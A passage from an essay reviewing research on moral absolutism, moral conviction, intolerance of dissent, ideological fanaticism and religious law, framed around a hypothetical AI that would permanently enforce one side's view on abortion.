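- Wanting the values to "be reflected in this country's legal system".

Students' willingness to export their values averaged 3.64, just above the midpoint of 3.5. Absolutism, measured with statements such as "There is really only one proper way to think and behave morally", averaged 2.73. Students who scored higher on absolutism tended to be more willing to export their values, with a correlation of 0.51. Absolutism also accounted for 83% of the link between conservatism and exporting values, a much larger share than in the national survey.

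Utah is an unusual place to study this. Mormons, whose church sends many of its young members on missions, made up 45% of the sample. They averaged 3.99 on exporting, compared with 3.49 for students of other religions and 3.22 for students with no religion. The overall average would probably have been below the midpoint at a university with fewer missionaries.

No item on the scale clearly involves forcing values on anyone. When someone explains her values, the listener can still disagree. Even the item about the legal system is ambiguous, because the instructions gave free speech and racial equality as examples of moral values. A student who wrote down "free speech" and wanted the law to protect it would score highly, although that law would also protect her critics.

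The legal item also fitted the rest of the scale less well than the two items about personal persuasion, as did the item about supporting organisations. Peterson and colleagues suggest that the legal and organisational items may partly reflect a general preference for regulation by institutions. If so, wanting to persuade people is at least partly different from wanting to make laws, and a high exporting score is poor evidence that someone wants enforcement. Peterson's other research found that exporters had slightly positive attitudes towards other people, whereas absolutists who avoided or disparaged those who disagreed with them were more hostile.

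If people export values to feel surer of them, the abortion machine would be a poor substitute for persuasion. It would stop the neighbour's side from having abortions without changing their minds. The woman using it would still live among people who thought she was wrong, and they would now also have a grievance.

### Absolutism and support for bans

The most direct evidence on when disapproval becomes a demand for prohibition comes from nine studies by Goyal, De Gregori and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Absolutism Drives Support for Bans*. They wanted to explain why, among Americans who think abortion is wrong, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to want it outlawed in all cases. A similar gap exists for marijuana. Goyal and her colleagues suspected that moral absolutism explained the difference. An absolutist who thinks abortion is wrong thinks it is wrong for everybody, while a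 relativist can think it is wrong by her own standards without applying those standards to others.

*Moral absolutism explains support for bans better than conservative or liberal ideology* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which participants rated how immoral they found 11 practices and said whether each should be banned. The practices included some that liberals tend to oppose, such as gun ownership, some that conservatives tend to oppose, such as abortion, and some that nearly everyone opposes, such as bribery. The more immoral participants thought a practice was, the more they supported banning it, and this link was stronger among conservatives.

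Two further studies tested whether absolutism or some other trait explained this. They controlled for how much people relied on moral rules, focused on avoiding bad outcomes, and cared about harm, fairness, loyalty and similar concerns. They also controlled for how intense, certain and central to people's identity their attitudes were. Absolutism still predicted support for banning whatever people thought immoral, so absolutists don't want more bans merely because they feel more strongly.

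All of this is correlational, so Goyal and her colleagues also ran two experiments on support for bans. In the first, participants read about a fictional foreign culture whose people were either moral absolutists or moral relativists. Both liberals and conservatives who read about the relativists were less supportive of banning practices they opposed. In the second, the researchers set up a real Change.org petition to ban hunting and showed participants invented social media comments about hunting. People who read relativist comments were less likely to sign than people who read absolutist ones.

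The hunting petition is valuable because signing it was a real act, if an easy one, and the law it called for would bind other people. But as Dolan describes the experiments, both compared relativist material with absolutist material, so a difference in support for the petition could come from the absolutist comments raising it, the relativist comments lowering it, or both. Comments implying that hunting is a matter of perspective may have made hunting seem less wrong, as well as making people less willing to ban what they consider wrong.

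The experiments also suggest that support for bans can be unstable. If a few strangers' comments can change whether someone signs, her signature is a weak guide to what she will want next year, let alone for ever. But many of the participants probably had mild views about hunting, so we can't assume that a committed animal rights activist would be as easy to sway.

Absolutism may appeal to people partly because it offers certainty. In another of the nine studies, people who were rushed agreed more with absolutist statements than people who could take their time. Psychologists use time pressure to raise the "need for closure", the desire for a definite answer and an end to doubt. Goyal, Savani and Morris linked the same need to refusing compromise in five studies of 1,377 people, reported in *Why do some people refuse to compromise their positions on politicized practices?* A machine that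 settled the abortion question permanently would offer an extreme form of closure. But anyone considering it would have more than a few seconds to think, and might reach a less absolute view than the rushed participants did.

A critic could object that so-called absolutists do care about consequences. *No absolutism here* (2016) makes this argument about genetically modified food, replying to researchers who had described many of its opponents as absolutely opposed and insensitive to consequences. In the researchers' own data, the best predictor of wanting regulation was how harmful people thought the food was, even among the absolutists. Goyal and her colleagues allowed for how much people care about harm in general, but people who care equally about harm can disagree about whether marijuana is harmful.

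If perceived harm is what matters, evidence that a practice is harmless ought to reduce support for banning it. But Baron thinks that people who find something repugnant tend to adopt beliefs about its harms that suit them, and would find new ones if the old ones were disproved. For example, opponents of human cloning point to various bad consequences, but he expects they would still oppose it if all those problems disappeared.

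### Left and right

Conservatives seem to be more absolutist than liberals on average. Goyal and her colleagues analysed millions of tweets and found that people who followed only Republican politicians and accounts used words such as "always" and "never" more than people who followed only Democratic ones. The gap was about twice as large in tweets about moral matters as in other tweets. They also used data from the World Values Survey, in which nearly 100,000 people in 59 countries over 30 years chose between two statements about good and evil. People on the right more often chose the statement that there are "absolutely clear guidelines", even after the researchers allowed for religiosity, age and social class.

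Yet conservatives did not support more bans overall. Dolan quotes Goyal as saying that this surprised her and that a liberal who thinks in absolutes can look very similar to a conservative who does.

Conservatives' moral judgments are more closely tied to support for bans than liberals' are, yet their average support is no higher. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that when either group rates a practice 4 out of 7 for immorality, its support for a ban is 40%. Each extra point of immorality adds 5 percentage points of support among liberals and 10 among conservatives. For a practice they rate 7, liberal support is 55% and conservative support is 70%. For a practice they rate 1, it is 25% and 10%. If both groups spread their ratings evenly over the scale, both average 40%, because conservatives' higher support for banning what they condemn is offset by their lower support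 for banning what they don't.

The choice of issues also affects which side looks more eager to impose its values. *Binding Morality and Perceived Harm as Sources of Moral Regulation Law Support* starts from the finding that political and religious conservatives support laws regulating traditional or religious morality more than liberals do. It attributes this partly to a moral outlook that includes absolutism and puts the group's needs above the individual's. A survey limited to such laws will make conservatives look more coercive, while one about guns and hunting could make liberals look more coercive. The General Social Survey question about accepting Jesus has the same problem, because it doesn't count liberals who try to spread their own morality by persuading friends to give up meat or flying.

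A single left-right scale also leaves out people who distrust bans of every kind, such as the libertarians in Tetlock's study who reserved their anger for moral busybodies. Libertarians are not simply relativists. In *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, which gave 8,078 people a questionnaire about ethics, they scored 0.58 standard deviations above conservatives on relativism but 0.25 below liberals. So the group most opposed to legal coercion in principle is slightly less relativist than liberals, who favour a good deal of regulation. Some libertarians presumably reject the machine because they regard individual liberty as an absolute moral principle.

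*Political correctness and the alt-right* treats absolutism as a possible source of extreme attitudes on both the left and the right, since activists on either side can divide people into good and bad. If the neighbour believes that the right to an abortion holds everywhere and always, he has the same kind of reason to want his own machine as the woman has to want hers.

### What people mean when they call morality objective

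Goyal asks people directly whether moral rules vary, while other psychologists ask them about disagreements. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley developed the best-known method. They tell a participant that another person disagrees with her about a moral issue and ask whether both of them can be right. If she says that at least one must be mistaken, they count her as an objectivist about that issue, someone who thinks its answer is true whatever anybody believes. Goodwin and Darley's *The Perceived Objectivity of Ethical Beliefs* (2009) considers what this research implies for public policy.

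*Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that ordinary people are objectivists about some moral issues and relativists about others. Philosophers had long assumed that people were objectivists about all moral issues, but recent studies have found relativist answers more often than objectivist ones. Goodwin and Darley also showed that believing others agree can make a moral claim seem objective. Their participants gave more objectivist answers when the researchers raised the apparent level of agreement.

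People who know that the public is divided over abortion may be less inclined to think it has an objectively correct answer, which could restrain them from imposing their own view. But Morgan and Skitka's work on perceived objectivity suggests that strong moral conviction has the opposite effect, and people who spend their time among fellow campaigners may overestimate how many others agree with them.

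Goodwin and Darley found that the more objective people thought a moral issue was, the less comfortable they were with someone who disagreed with them about it. The psychologist Jennifer Wright has proposed that such judgments serve to regulate which issues are open to debate. In her account, treating an issue as relative leaves room for debate, while treating it as objective closes the debate and makes it acceptable to prohibit the act, or even the defence of it.

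Moss and colleagues doubt the second half of this. If a moral claim is only true for the person who makes it, there is nothing to debate, just as two people stop arguing about a painting once one of them says that taste is subjective. They propose instead that people use these statements to signal how much disagreement they will tolerate. To test this, they showed 210 Americans a survey answer from a man called John. Half read that he thought only one side in a moral disagreement could be correct, and the rest that he thought each side could be correct by its own standards. Participants judged the relativist John to be more tolerant, more empathic and a better person, and preferred him as a friend or neighbour.

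In a second study, participants thought objectivists took morality more seriously. When the researchers asked about particular issues, the ratings depended on whether the person being rated shared the participant's view. In a fourth study, participants changed their own answers when asked to impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them, but not when they merely learned that such a person would evaluate them. People evidently know how an objectivist answer sounds, but the last result gives little support to the idea that they tailor their answers to an audience without being asked.

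The signalling theory could explain some of the link between absolutism and support for bans. If some people who agree that there is one correct morality really mean "I won't put up with this", their answer would predict support for bans because the two questions measure nearly the same attitude. Intolerance may also lead to absolutism, rather than the other way round. Moss and colleagues cite an experiment by Yilmaz and colleagues in which making people more tolerant of other groups made them less objectivist about morality. Goyal's experiments changed people's moral philosophy and found less support for bans, so the influence could run both ways.

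The questionnaires add to the confusion by combining separate beliefs. In the World Values Survey, the alternative to "absolutely clear guidelines" was that good and evil depend "entirely upon the circumstances". A doctor might believe that every abortion is objectively either right or wrong, depending on the woman's health and how far the pregnancy has gone. She is an objectivist but would probably choose the relativist statement. Critics of the question about disagreement worry that participants misunderstand it. A person who says that both sides "can be correct" may only mean that both have sensible reasons.

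Neither absolutism nor relativism determines how to treat people who disagree. An absolutist who believes that everyone, everywhere, has a duty to let others follow their own consciences would have to refuse to use the machine. A relativist may believe that moral claims are true only by the standards of some culture. If her own culture's standards require her to prevent abortion wherever it occurs, relativism by itself gives her no reason to leave the machine off.

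## Intolerance of dissent, from avoidance to fanaticism

Whatever the woman decides about abortion, her neighbour will go on telling people that she is wrong, so she also has to decide how to treat him. People who can't stand an opinion respond to those who hold it in ways that differ greatly in severity:

- They keep their distance, by avoiding such people as friends, partners or colleagues.
- They silence them, by deleting their comments or shouting down their speeches.
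- They deny them rights, such as the right to hold a rally or teach in a school.
- They attack them, or support others who do.

Evidence that moral conviction makes people avoid their opponents does not show that it also makes them want to censor or hurt them. Most studies measure only one of these responses, and one can occur without the others. A woman can refuse to date a man who supports abortion and still defend his right to campaign for it, and a conscript can shoot at people he would happily have lived beside.

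The abortion machine doesn't fit neatly anywhere on the list. It would control what the neighbour's side could do but might leave him free to complain. Its owner could safely let him, since complaints would no longer change anything. While the machine was still being built, though, its supporters would have a strong motive to silence him.

### Keeping one's distance

In 2005 Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis measured intolerance by how far students placed their chair from another student's. Bauman and Helzer (2023) describe the procedure in *Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others*. Each participant expected to meet another student, supposedly for research on how people get to know one another, and learned beforehand that this student was strongly pro-choice. The experimenter led the participant to a room where a jacket and a book bag lay on one chair. He acted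 surprised that the other student wasn't there, asked the participant to take a chair from a stack by the wall, and left to look for the student. When he came back, he measured the distance between the two chairs.

Pro-life participants with stronger moral conviction about abortion sat further away, while pro-choice participants with stronger conviction sat closer. Both patterns held after the researchers controlled for the strength of the students' attitudes, which they had measured in class at the start of the semester. Jennifer Wright and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2008 and found similar effects when the expected partner was a pro-life student and when they used other issues. These results deserve more trust than most in this field because the researchers observed behavior instead of asking questions, and participants had no obvious reason to think that anyone cared where they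 sat.

Surveys by Skitka's group found the same tendency in a wide range of relationships. People with stronger moral conviction about an issue were less comfortable with those who disagreed about it, not only as close friends or romantic partners but also as shopkeepers and doctors. Agreement about abortion, for example, matters much more in a marriage than in buying groceries. Skitka and colleagues report that the pattern also appeared in China.

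Bauman and Helzer think people avoid moral opponents because they blame the disagreement on bad character. People who see the right answer as obvious and applicable to everybody don't believe an opponent could have missed it merely because of where he grew up. This resembles naive realism, except that the opponent seems wicked instead of biased or uninformed.

One study found no link between moral conviction and prejudice, but Skitka and colleagues point out that it ignored which side participants were on. That could easily hide an effect. If the chair experiment had combined the results from both sides, the students who moved closer would have cancelled out those who moved away.

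Even if moral conviction makes people avoid their opponents more, the typical level of avoidance seems low. According to Skeptic Research Center's *Research Report SPAS 002* (2025), most Democrats and Republicans "slightly disagree" that it would irritate them if a member of the other party dated someone in their family, lived next door or worked with them. Slight disagreement doesn't mean they would welcome this contact, however, and belonging to different parties isn't the same as disagreeing morally about abortion.

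Avoidance can also be an alternative to enforcement. If the woman only wants to live among people who share her values, she can move to a town where most people do, and doesn't need an AI that controls what happens in Japan. But she would then meet fewer people like her neighbour, and might never learn that he too worries about some of the reasons women give for having abortions.

### Deleting the other side's comments

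Many ordinary people now have some power to censor, because they moderate online forums or the comments on their own pages. In *Censoring political opposition online*, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2020) ran three studies in which supporters of causes such as abortion rights or gun rights decided which comments to delete from what they thought were online forums. They were more likely to delete comments that opposed their cause, even polite ones. The bias was stronger in people whose identity was "fused" with the cause, meaning they felt the cause was part of who they were.

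A moderator can remove an opponent's words with one click, without arguing or facing a vote, so this experiment is closer than a survey to the choice to impose one's values through AI. It also shows that some people will delete courteous dissent as well as abuse. But a deleted commenter can post somewhere else, and a moderator who deletes more of the other side's comments may still leave most of them up. The experiment therefore shows bias against opposing comments but doesn't measure how many people would remove the other side completely.

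### Asking about the right groups

Political scientists have mostly studied the denial of rights. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer began this work with a national survey in 1954, during the anti-communist panic led by Senator Joseph McCarthy. He asked Americans whether communists, atheists and others with unpopular views should be allowed to give a speech, teach, or have their books in the public library. The General Social Survey later adopted similar questions, and respondents became much more tolerant over the decades.

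People can tolerate only what they object to, so a communist who would let another communist speak is supporting his own side rather than showing tolerance. The groups a survey asks about therefore affect who looks tolerant. In a student thesis, Daniel used the 2014 General Social Survey's questions about atheists, racists, communists, militarists, homosexuals and anti-American Muslim clergymen. Almost everyone will have nothing against at least one of these groups. *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era* notes that conservatives were more tolerant than liberals of the right-wing groups in the survey, which made it hard to argue that people were applying a neutral principle of free speech.

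John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus proposed a solution in 1979. They asked people to choose the group they liked least from a list that included controversial groups on the left and the right, then asked which rights that group should have. They concluded that much of the apparent growth in tolerance since the 1950s was an illusion. Americans had become less worried about communists, but many were as willing as before to restrict the rights of the groups that now worried them.

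Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose 60% of people dislike communists in the first survey and 20% in the second. In both years, everyone who doesn't dislike communists would let them speak, and so would a quarter of those who do. By Stouffer's method, tolerance rises from 55% to 85%. Now suppose that everyone dislikes some group, and that in both years a quarter of people would let the group they like least speak. By the newer method, tolerance stays at 25%, because people are no more willing than before to let a group they dislike speak.

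The newer method also has a weakness. It covers only the worst case, so someone who would ban Nazis and nobody else gets the same score as someone who would ban Nazis and twenty other groups.

The choice of method still affects current disputes. Heterodox Academy's *The Skeptics are Wrong Part 3* argues that the General Social Survey greatly overestimates tolerance among American students because it asks about speakers who are no longer very controversial, such as "a homosexual". The essay reports much more intolerance, particularly among students on the left, when the questions concern speakers whom people strongly dislike today, but it adds that this finding can't be generalized to the left or right as a whole. Heterodox Academy has a stake in the answer because it campaigns for a wider range of views on campus, but its objection to the old questions is sound.

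A survey about the abortion machine would need the same care. It should ask the woman whether pro-choice campaigners should keep every right that might help them repeal her ban, including the right to vote, rather than whether atheists may give speeches.

### Left, right and the extremes

In *Political Intolerance, Right and Left* (2014), Jarret Crawford and Jane Pilanski suggested that whether conservatives or liberals seem less tolerant depends on whom researchers ask them about. Psychologists had long believed that conservatives were less tolerant. Crawford and Pilanski varied whether participants judged left-wing or right-wing targets, such as campaigners for or against gay rights. Across seven judgments, conservatives were more intolerant of left-wing targets and liberals of right-wing ones. How threatening participants found the target fully accounted for both relationships.

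Other laboratories reached similar conclusions about antipathy. Crawford (2015) reports that conservatives disliked groups such as atheists about as much as liberals disliked groups such as evangelical Christians, in both representative and convenience samples. *The Ideological-Conflict Hypothesis*, by Brandt, Reyna and colleagues, combined work from three laboratories and argued that the psychology behind intolerance is not exclusive to liberals or conservatives.

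Although the two sides are equal in their dislike, Jost, Goya-Tocchetto and Kay (2023), in *The Psychology of Left-Right Political Polarization*, stress that they differ in many values and personality traits, and in how readily they justify an unequal status quo. Van Prooijen, Krouwel and colleagues (2015), in *Fear among the extremes*, found that people at both political extremes looked down on a broad range of social groups, but that hostility to immigrants was greater on the right.

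The finding about threat may matter more for permanent enforcement than the left-right comparison does. If people restrict opponents because they feel threatened, few things would make them less tolerant than a rival close to finishing a machine that nobody could switch off. The woman and her neighbour might both have been tolerant until they heard about each other's offer. However, these studies measured threat and intolerance together, and people may also call a group threatening because they already want to restrict it.

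Van Prooijen and Krouwel (2017) studied extremism rather than ideology in *Extreme political beliefs predict dogmatic intolerance*. They define dogmatic intolerance as a tendency to reject any ideology other than one's own and regard it as inferior. Stevens (2017) describes their three studies in detail in *Dogmatic Intolerance on the Left and Right*.

The first study asked 409 people in the Netherlands and Germany how far they agreed with statements such as "I believe that everyone should think like me". Those on the right scored higher overall, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for extremism, since people near either end of the political scale scored higher than moderates.

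The second study found the same pattern among 497 Americans, who also chose the group they disliked most from seven left-wing and seven right-wing ones. Participants with extreme views most wanted everyone to think like them, but they were no more likely than moderates to want to restrict the disliked group's political rights. Perhaps moderates are just as willing to ban a group once they dislike it enough.

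In the third study, the researchers randomly assigned 188 Americans to write about a political opinion they held strongly or one they held weakly. Those who wrote about a strong opinion were more dogmatic about it, more willing to protest for it and more inclined to deny free speech to people who disagreed. They also expressed more support for antisocial behaviour, for example by saying they could imagine sympathising with people who used violence for the cause. Their place on the left-right scale made no difference to these effects.

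Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a correlation, but participants chose their own topics, so the experiment can't separate the strength of an opinion from the importance of its subject. Someone might have written about abortion as a strong opinion and parking charges as a weak one, and few people can imagine sympathising with violence over parking charges.

Extreme views also seem to last longer. *Persistent beliefs* reanalysed a study that followed 5,812 people through a referendum and found that those with extreme views changed their political orientation less across three measurements than moderates did. The scale could explain part of this difference, because a person at the far end can move in only one direction. A referendum campaign is also short compared with a lifetime. Still, the finding suggests that the people most certain of their views may have more reason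 than others to expect to keep them, at least for a while.

### Tolerance as restraint

The psychologists Maykel Verkuyten and Kumar Yogeeswaran have argued that toleration is more than an absence of prejudice, since people can only tolerate what they object to. A person who disapproves of Islam tolerates a mosque if he could try to stop its construction but decides not to, perhaps because he values religious freedom. He still objects, but he has a stronger reason not to act on his objection. He can also set limits, and might refuse to tolerate a preacher who called for violence.

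On this account, the woman could tolerate her neighbour without softening her view of abortion, if some other commitment outweighed her wish to stop him. Her toleration would be fragile, because she has to keep that commitment in mind, while her objection comes to her without effort. An experiment reviewed by Skitka and colleagues is consistent with this: the link between moral conviction and intolerance was stronger when people were occupied with a second task and weaker when they were in a mindful state.

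Liberty itself could be the stronger commitment. Skitka's definition allows people to hold free speech or self-government with moral conviction, and someone who did might refuse the machine however much she agreed with its values.

Evidence suggests that supporting liberty in the abstract may do little to make people tolerant. In 1960 the political scientists James Prothro and Charles Grigg reported that voters in two American cities agreed almost unanimously with general principles of democracy, such as minority rights, but were deeply divided about particular cases, such as whether a communist who had won an election should be allowed to take office. Teaching people about their rights may not help much either. Donald Green and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned more than 1,000 students in 59 high school classrooms to either ordinary civics lessons or an enhanced course on constitutional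 rights and civil liberties. The enhanced course increased students' knowledge but not their support for civil liberties.

Neither study measured moral conviction, so the few people who hold liberty as a moral conviction may still behave differently from the many who merely agree with it. Researchers could measure people's moral conviction about free speech and abortion, then have them moderate a forum and record whose comments they delete. If conviction about free speech works as a restraint, it should reduce deletions most among people who also have strong moral convictions about abortion, since they would otherwise delete the most.

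Even a sincere conviction about liberty can lead a person to favour enforcement. The neighbour thinks his machine would protect freedom by stopping governments from controlling women's bodies. A more ambitious version might permanently prevent every kind of religious or political oppression, and its designer could describe this as tolerance. Anyone who refused it would have to believe that people should be free to change the rules, even if they might choose worse ones. A person can care a great deal about individual liberty without holding that belief about self-government.

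### Conviction and violence

In the Global Terrorism Database, a large public record of attacks, anti-abortion activists are the most common perpetrators of terrorism in the United States. After the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022, people using the name Jane's Revenge claimed responsibility for attacks on anti-abortion organisations. But tens of millions of Americans have strong moral views about abortion, and only a tiny fraction have ever attacked anyone or burned anything down, so strong conviction alone cannot explain the violence.

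Surveys and experiments on support for violence mostly measure what people would excuse. Van Prooijen and Krouwel measured sympathy for an attacker, which people can feel without giving anything up or committing themselves to violence. Such sympathy could still help violent people if it led sympathizers to hide them or give them money, but none of these studies tracked participants' later behavior.

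In 2017, Scott Atran, Ángel Gómez and colleagues published research with combatants on the front line against the Islamic State in Iraq, including Kurdish fighters, and compared it with online studies of several thousand people in Spain. They concluded that people were most willing to make great sacrifices when they held sacred values and felt completely at one with a group that shared them. They call such people "devoted actors". Some fighters said they would put their values before their families, and they considered an army's spiritual strength more important than its weapons or numbers.

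The researchers interviewed people whom surveys of students never reach, but only in small numbers and only after they had joined the fighting. Their devotion may have been as much a result of fighting as a reason for it. Many were also defending their homes against the Islamic State, and a willingness to die for a sacred value can make a person brave without making him a fanatic.

Willingness to use violence is a poor predictor of who would use the abortion machine, because fighting means risking one's life and using the machine doesn't. Someone far less devoted than a front-line soldier might be willing to use it. But a devoted actor who thinks sacrifice proves his sincerity may see little honour in leaving the struggle to a machine.

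### The argument about ideological fanatics

David Althaus and colleagues argue that a small number of people with extreme values could do immense harm with advanced AI. Their essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) defines fanaticism by three marks:

- Absolute certainty about both facts and morality.
- A division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them".
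- Willingness to use any means necessary, including brutal violence.

They think each mark comes in degrees, and that the most dangerous people have all of them strongly. A Nazi who was unsure of his racial theories could still change his mind, and a hateful man who refused to use violence would do less damage. They also warn against confusing fanaticism with strong moral conviction. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he sought allies across racial lines, stayed open to evidence and rejected violence.

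This distinction limits what we can learn about AI from studies of moral conviction. The people who score highest on Skitka's scale include both fanatics and people who are not, because her questions don't ask about hatred or violence. A survey that found many people with strong convictions would not show that many of them were fanatics.

Althaus and colleagues claim that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion in China and the mass killings under Stalin, Mao and Hitler. They counted intentional mass killings but not accidental famines or pandemics. The ten cases account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in all 116 events that killed more than 100,000 people. They attribute the other two cases, the atrocities in the Congo under King Leopold of Belgium and the First World War, mainly to greed and to competition between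 states, respectively.

The exact count depends on how they grouped events, as they acknowledge. They split the Second World War into three entries and class all three as fanatical. If the war were a single entry, six of the remaining eight cases would be fanatical and two new cases would join the list, so the total could be anywhere from six to eight out of ten. That range would still support their main point that fanatics were involved in most of the killing.

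A list of the worst cases of fanaticism doesn't show that most fanatical movements commit atrocities, because it leaves out movements that were equally certain and hateful but never gained power, or gained it and became more moderate. Historians would need to count those too before anyone could estimate how dangerous a given group of fanatics is.

### Why a minority could matter more than the average

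Althaus and colleagues estimate very roughly that 6% to 12% of the world's population could count as ideological fanatics. The estimate relies largely on survey answers that endorse religious or political violence, and respondents may not mean what they say. Even if it is correct, around nine in ten people are not fanatics, and the fanatics would lose a fair vote on permanently enforcing their values.

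A group might be able to impose its values permanently without majority support. Suppose that over several decades 20 groups each have one chance to take control of an AI powerful enough to do this, and that each group has a 5% chance of being willing. The average group is strongly against the idea, but the chance that at least one of the 20 is willing is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and one is enough because the result can't be undone.

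These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the groups decide independently and that nobody stops the one that says yes, though the other 19 would have good reason to. But it also assumes that fanatics are no more likely than anyone else to get a chance, whereas Althaus and colleagues think they may try harder to seize power. Lenin and Mao both led violent revolutions, and people who doubt themselves and dislike bloodshed rarely attempt a coup.

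The essay also gives reasons to expect fanatics to fail. They reject inconvenient evidence and quarrel with possible allies, and the regimes they now control have only a small share of the world's economy. These weaknesses take time to matter, so they would offer less protection if fanatics obtained a decisive AI early.

Fanatics who gained control would be unusually likely to want to make their values permanent. Some philosophers hope that humanity will go through a "long reflection", in which people think carefully about their values before doing anything irreversible. In an earlier post, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus observes that fanatical ideologies typically forbid questioning and treat doubters as evil. Their followers would therefore see a long reflection as a threat. An AI that tried to work out what a fanatic would want if he were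 wiser might not help either, because his ideal self might be someone who never wavers.

Althaus and colleagues supplemented this argument with a survey that comes closer than most to asking about something permanent. They questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their criteria. Participants counted as supporting eternal punishment only if they said that people should create a hell for the evil if none existed, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever", and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. The last condition excludes people who were thinking only of a few tyrants, since 1% of humanity is about 80 million people. Between 11% and 14% of participants met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

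The result is disturbing but calls for a lot of caution. The analysis left out almost two-thirds of respondents, many participants contradicted themselves, and people often click through strange hypothetical questions online without much thought. Supporting punishment for the wicked is also different from supporting a system that makes everyone obey one's own rules. The woman might want the machine because it would prevent abortions without punishing anybody. The survey does show that the word "forever" doesn't by itself put everyone off.

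### Objections to blaming fanaticism

One reader of the essay objected that ideology often just accompanies conflicts that would have happened anyway. The Mongols, in his example, killed enormous numbers of people to build an empire and didn't need to think their victims evil. He blamed large imbalances of power and wanted to prevent anyone from becoming strong enough to dominate the rest. Althaus replied that the values of whoever holds the power matter most, and that conquerors who only want territory are more open to compromise.

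Both could be right about different parts of the problem of permanent enforcement. Nobody can impose values on the whole world without a vast advantage in power, so preventing anyone from gaining that advantage would stop fanatics and non-fanatics alike. But if somebody does gain it, a fanatic would care about abortion everywhere, while a conqueror who only wants obedience and taxes would have little reason to care about it.

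A doctoral student in sociology who identified as Chinese-Indonesian objected that dangerous ideologies don't always look like zealotry. The student argued that confident liberal and technocratic views can come to seem like neutral common sense and so escape scrutiny. The student gave the example of Indonesia, where the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in an anti-communist purge in 1965 and 1966. Western governments that claimed to be defending freedom encouraged the killers and gave them intelligence.

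Althaus accepted that the United States bore substantial responsibility for the killings but blamed them on fanatical anti-communism, which he said betrayed liberal principles. Another reader pointed out that Marxists make the same excuse when they say that Stalin betrayed communism. Althaus also said that liberal democracies have courts, elections and a free press that can expose and correct such crimes. This is the better argument because it concerns how institutions work rather than who counts as a true liberal. But permanent enforcement by an AI would remove those means of correction, whatever values it enforced.

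The student's objection also exposes a gap in the three marks. A committee of calm, well-meaning officials could fix a set of values permanently without hating anyone or using violence, especially if they believed reason required those values. They would need to be very sure of themselves, but they might not notice their own certainty. Another reader worried that people who care about the very long-term future could become fanatics themselves, because almost any act can seem justified if it protects trillions of future lives. Althaus and colleagues concede a similar danger in a footnote about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

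Any plan to keep AI away from fanatics also needs someone to decide who the fanatics are. One commenter preferred to hold everyone with power accountable to the people their decisions affect, instead of judging their beliefs. Research on false polarization supports this caution about judging beliefs, because two neighbours who each exaggerated the other's extremism would each report the other as a fanatic.

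## Religious commitment and the enforcement of religious rules

The woman may oppose abortion because of her religion without wanting to force the whole religion on her neighbour, though he may assume that she does. His assumption confuses four things. She may be devout, praying every day and letting faith guide many of her decisions. She may have a religious conviction about abortion, meaning that her view on this one issue reflects her religious beliefs. She may be a fundamentalist, who believes that scripture or religious law has a single true meaning which believers must follow unchanged. And she may want the state to base its laws on her religion. Many people fit only one of these descriptions.

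### Religious conviction without moral conviction

*Moral and religious convictions* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2018) pooled 19 studies of 12,284 people and 30 issues. Participants rated how much their attitude on an issue reflected their moral convictions and, separately, their religious convictions. The average correlation between the two ratings was 0.38. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat the two as the same only if the correlation was above 0.70, and no issue reached that level. The correlation was slightly stronger among religious people, but this difference explained only about 1% of the variation in moral conviction.

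Most of the studies measured religious conviction with a single question, which tends to lower correlations, and nearly all the participants were American. Skitka and colleagues accept that the results might be very different in a country such as Indonesia, where almost everyone thinks morality is impossible without God.

The two kinds of conviction also seem to have different effects. In *Gut Reactions*, Wisneski, Lytle and Skitka (2009) asked 727 American adults whether they trusted the Supreme Court to make the right decision about physician-assisted suicide. People with stronger moral conviction about the issue trusted the Court less, while more religious people trusted it more. Both effects were small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. Both groups answered faster, which the researchers took as a sign of gut feeling rather than careful thought.

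They give an example of this distrust from 2006, when campaigners against same-sex marriage in California won a case in an appeal court but still told their supporters not to trust the courts. The campaigners wanted a constitutional amendment that would take the decision away from judges.

When the Supreme Court upheld Oregon's assisted suicide law, people with strong religious convictions thought the ruling unfair but, unlike those who opposed it on moral grounds, considered the Court as legitimate as before. Religious conviction also differed from moral conviction in how it related to voting. In the 2008 presidential election, people with stronger religious convictions about the issue they considered most important were less likely to intend to vote.

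Skitka and colleagues attribute the difference to where the beliefs come from. A man who avoids pork because religious authorities forbid it would probably start eating it if they changed their minds, but a man who avoids it because he thinks killing animals is wrong would not. Believers may also expect only their own community to share a religious conviction, so the researchers suggest that it might produce less intolerance than a moral one. They had not tested this. I expect it depends on what the authorities teach, since a believer who defers to a church that demands a ban may support the ban without any strong moral feeling of her own.

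Having an AI enforce a rule permanently is also riskier for a believer who defers to her church. If the church reversed its teaching, the AI would keep enforcing the old rule.

### Support for religious law

Pew surveyed nearly 55,000 people in three dozen countries between January and May 2024, according to ThePrint's *24% Indians identify as religious nationalists*. Pew Research Center's *Should religious texts influence national laws?* covers 35 of those countries. In nine, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya, at least half of adults wanted the main local scripture or teachings to have a great deal of influence on national law. In another nine, including Australia, France and Britain, at least half wanted the Bible to have no influence. In the United States, 49% wanted the Bible to have at least a fair amount of influence.

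Devout people were usually more likely to want the Bible to have a great deal of influence, but many did not. Among Americans who pray daily, 40% wanted this, compared with 9% of those who pray less often. Nationality could matter more than faith. In Colombia, 41% of people with no religion wanted this, compared with 16% of Christians in Spain.

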